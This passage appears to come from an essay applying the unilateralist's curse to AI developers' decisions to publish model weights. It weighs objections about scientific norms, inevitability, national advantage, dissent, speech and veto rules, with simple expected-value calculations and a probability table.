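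A developer that releases weights could answer that the journals planned to hold back only a few papers, whereas closed developers withhold every leading model. This is a good objection to withholding harmless models, or to keeping them from researchers indefinitely, but it doesn't show that the norm of openness requires letting anyone download a dangerous model. A microbiologist can publish findings about a pathogen without sending samples to anyone who asks, and other laboratories can still obtain samples under suitable controls. AI developers could likewise publish their methods and let researchers examine the weights securely. This would be less convenient than a download. The developer might also favour friendly researchers, so an independent body should preferably choose who gets access.

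Scientific culture may make the unilateralist's curse worse. Bostrom and colleagues note that scientists now win prizes for being original and being first, which rewards the person who publishes while others hesitate. A developer that appeals to scientific norms should therefore consider scientists' habits of restraint as well as their practice of publishing.

### Others will release anyway

This argument is true when an equivalent model is already public, as it was for some of the later releases described above. Commey adds that a substitute has to be adequate for the particular task. A model that matches another at finding software flaws may be much worse at carrying out an attack. The argument is weaker when an equivalent model is only predicted to become public.

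Suppose that V* is the value to the common good of making some ability publicly available for the first time, and that a developer puts the probability that someone else is about to do so at q. If someone else is, the developer's own release changes little. Its expected contribution is therefore

(1 − q) × V*

If V* is −1 and q is 90%, the result is −0.1. A higher q brings the result closer to zero but never makes it positive. The prediction lowers the estimated benefits of a release as well as the estimated harms, because researchers and defenders would also get a model from somebody else.

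Private gain can then decide whether a developer publishes. Suppose each of ten developers would gain 0.2 from publishing, in attention or recruits. Each will publish if it thinks q, the chance that at least one rival publishes, is above 80%. If they all expect a release, they all publish, and if they all expect restraint, none does, so either expectation proves correct. A little suspicion is enough to move them from restraint to release. If a developer thinks that each of its nine rivals has an independent 17% chance of publishing, q is already 81%, and the developer will publish.

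Joseph Rotblat decided in 1939 to keep quiet about uranium, although he assumed, correctly, that other physicists were doing similar experiments and could reveal the same thing. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others kept quiet too, for similar reasons. If each had decided that someone else was bound to talk, there would have been no period of silence.

A developer that sincerely believes others are about to publish can usually wait for one of them to go first. If it is right, the public waits only slightly longer, and if nobody publishes, its prediction was wrong. By waiting, the developer mainly loses the attention that goes to whoever publishes first, which is a private interest. There are exceptions, such as when a developer has good evidence that a rival will publish a less safe model and that releasing its own would prevent this.

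This argument is therefore weakest for the first developer to release a model at a given level of capability. That release also makes the argument true for developers who follow, as the falling marginal risk of later models showed. In August 2026, Z.ai could have said that another open model as capable as GLM-5.3 would soon appear, but there was none at the time.

### National advantage

The full title of Microsoft's letter refers to "American AI Leadership". China's government also promotes open models, and Mistral markets itself on European independence. Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) reports that Canada's national strategy describes open-source AI as an alternative to dependence on a few proprietary systems.

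The theory counts the wellbeing of everyone in every country as part of the common good. Independence can be part of it too, because Canada can depend less on foreign suppliers without making France depend on them more. But America and China can't both lead, so what one gains by overtaking the other is at least partly the other's loss. A developer that publishes weights to help its country lead is pursuing a national interest, so the principle of conformity, which is for agents concerned with the common good, doesn't directly apply to it. That hardly excuses the developer, because the people it puts at risk in other countries have even less reason to trust its judgement.

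The best reply is that it matters to everyone which country leads. Amodei fears that an authoritarian government could use superior AI for permanent military dominance and severe repression. If a release made that less likely, people in many countries would benefit. But the claim that it would is another estimate, and publishing weights is an odd way to secure a lead, since rivals can download them. Amodei himself wants to restrict China's supply of chips instead. He says that whether Chinese models are open is irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous might be one that a developer trained in secret for the army.

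The benefits of open weights cross borders as easily as the risks. For example, Hugging Face, an American company, relied on a Chinese model in July (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). This is a good argument for open models in general, but not for treating them as a national asset.

### Dissenters who were right

A more general objection is that people who defied their peers have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless America's military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues conceded in 2013 that their principle also seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which they called embarrassing.

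Hornbein's post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action with the examples of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a 1983 warning of American missiles to be false, and Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom. Hornbein argues that people already face heavy pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and punishment for dissent, and that adding a principle of conformity would slow progress in most fields. He thinks anyone who wants a person to hold back should point to a specific harm.

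Bostrom and colleagues give several replies:

- People may remember the successes better than the failures, especially if the successes were rarer but more spectacular.
- A wider group of voters might have supported the dissenter. Many members of the public would have voted for Ellsberg's leak.
- The curse may have done good by offsetting an excessive deference to authority. It would still be a bias, but removing it alone could have made things worse.
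- Humanity may have been lucky. The 2013 version compares the history of science to one large bet on innovation, which could have paid off even if it was unwise at the time.

The second reply explains some of the examples well. The people Tubman rescued would have voted for her, and the slaveholders who opposed her weren't pursuing the common good. A commenter on Hornbein's post makes a similar point about Ellsberg, whose colleagues had often taken part in what the Pentagon Papers exposed. Developers that sell closed models also have a financial interest in withholding weights, so a releaser has some reason to discount their opinion, but less reason to discount the opinions of independent experts or the potential victims of misuse.

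The reply about offsetting biases depends on whether developers today face more pressure to release or to withhold. In Galileo's time, the pressure against dissent was strong. Developers who release weights in 2026 have the public support of hundreds of companies, and both the American and Chinese governments have encouraged them. For the most capable models, though, developers have a profit motive to withhold, so the industry might release too few of these even with the curse. A developer could reasonably discount its estimate a little less for that reason, but it would still have to show that the pressure to withhold is stronger than the pressure to release.

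Another commenter on the post suggests that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". Groups need members who form their own opinions, because agreement is weak evidence if everyone got the idea from the same source. If most closed developers took their view of the danger from a few early writers on AI safety, there are fewer independent judgements against release than there are closed developers. But the same is true of judgements for release if they come from developers who all learned to admire open-source software.

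### Whether publishing weights is like speaking out

Galileo's writings could change the world only by persuading readers, who could check his arguments and reject them. Someone who downloads model weights can use them to attack a hospital without persuading anybody. A developer can therefore dissent by arguing that its peers exaggerate the danger, while keeping its weights private.

This distinction matters more than irreversibility. Ellsberg's leak was also irreversible, since nobody could make the public forget what it had read. The *Progressive* article on the hydrogen bomb is a harder case because it was plainly speech but also gave readers technical help. However, those readers still needed a large industrial programme to build a bomb, and model weights supply more of the skill itself than the article did.

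A developer may have a legal right to publish model weights and still have a moral reason not to. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing regime should protect free speech either way. That is sensible, because officials could abuse a power to block publication.

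A releaser can also argue that withholding does irreversible harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance might sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime", and Commey accepts that closed development could cause lasting losses through political capture or theft of the weights. If power could become permanently concentrated, waiting would not always be the safe choice. The releaser would need to show that this might happen during the wait, and that publishing this particular model would help prevent it. Both are hard to show for a delay of a few months.

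### Imposing risk on people who disagree

In the first table of developers, the principled dissenter and the typical developer had the same estimate of the harm from a release, but the dissenter valued the release at +0.5 and the typical developer valued it at −1. If most of the people affected share the typical developer's values, then by releasing, the dissenter makes the world worse by their values in order to improve it by its own.

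The dissenter may point out that everyone imposes risks on people who haven't agreed to them. Drivers do, and so do closed developers, whose customers and neighbours might prefer a world with more open models. If everyone had to consent, developers could neither publish weights nor withhold them. Sincerity therefore has some value, and a small risk with large benefits for others doesn't need unanimous approval.

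But drivers mostly share the benefits and risks of driving, under rules that the public can change. Someone harmed by an open model may get no benefit from it, and no later vote can withdraw the weights. The developer has also conceded that the harm is serious. It could make the release more acceptable by publishing a less dangerous version or helping to pay for defences. Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach that bases decisions on demonstrated safety and context, which would allow many open models without requiring the public to accept the most dangerous ones.

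Ellsberg had a better claim than a dissenter who relies only on strong convictions, because many of the people affected probably wanted what he wanted. A developer can look for similar support. Bostrom and colleagues worry that it may be impossible to consult outsiders about dangerous knowledge without revealing it, and suggest that experts could imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew it. This is less of a problem for weights, because a developer can describe what a model does without releasing it. Majority support for release would strengthen the developer's case but might not be enough, because the majority could be voting for cheap software even though a few people would suffer badly.

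If a developer has no such support, its values don't excuse it from conforming. It can keep arguing that openness is worth more than others think, but it shouldn't make them bear a serious and permanent risk for a good they don't value as highly.

### When one holdout blocks a good release

The unilateralist's curse also applies when one person can block a group's initiative. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agreed to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him, but a single giantess refused and he had to stay. Davis (2020) argues in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* that the person who objects is likely to be the one who most underestimates the initiative's value.

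A company that withholds its weights usually isn't a holdout in this sense, because others can publish theirs. A holdout could arise if several organisations jointly owned a model, or if a treaty required every government to approve a release. The table assumes that errors are independent and of the usual size.

| Approvals required | Harmful release goes ahead (V* = −1) | Beneficial release is blocked (V* = +1) |
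|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 29.2% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 49.9% |

Requiring more people to approve a release quickly reduces the number of harmful releases, but it also blocks more and more good ones. The principle of conformity therefore applies to cautious people as well. Under the assumptions that gave a threshold of 1 for four potential releasers, four people with vetoes should each object only if their estimate is below −1. Someone who expects a release to do slightly more harm than good should let it go ahead if the other three approve.

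A mistaken veto is easier to correct than a mistaken release, because whoever objected can change their mind later. Requiring unanimous approval may therefore be worth the drawbacks for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, while a majority vote would be a better rule for most other models.
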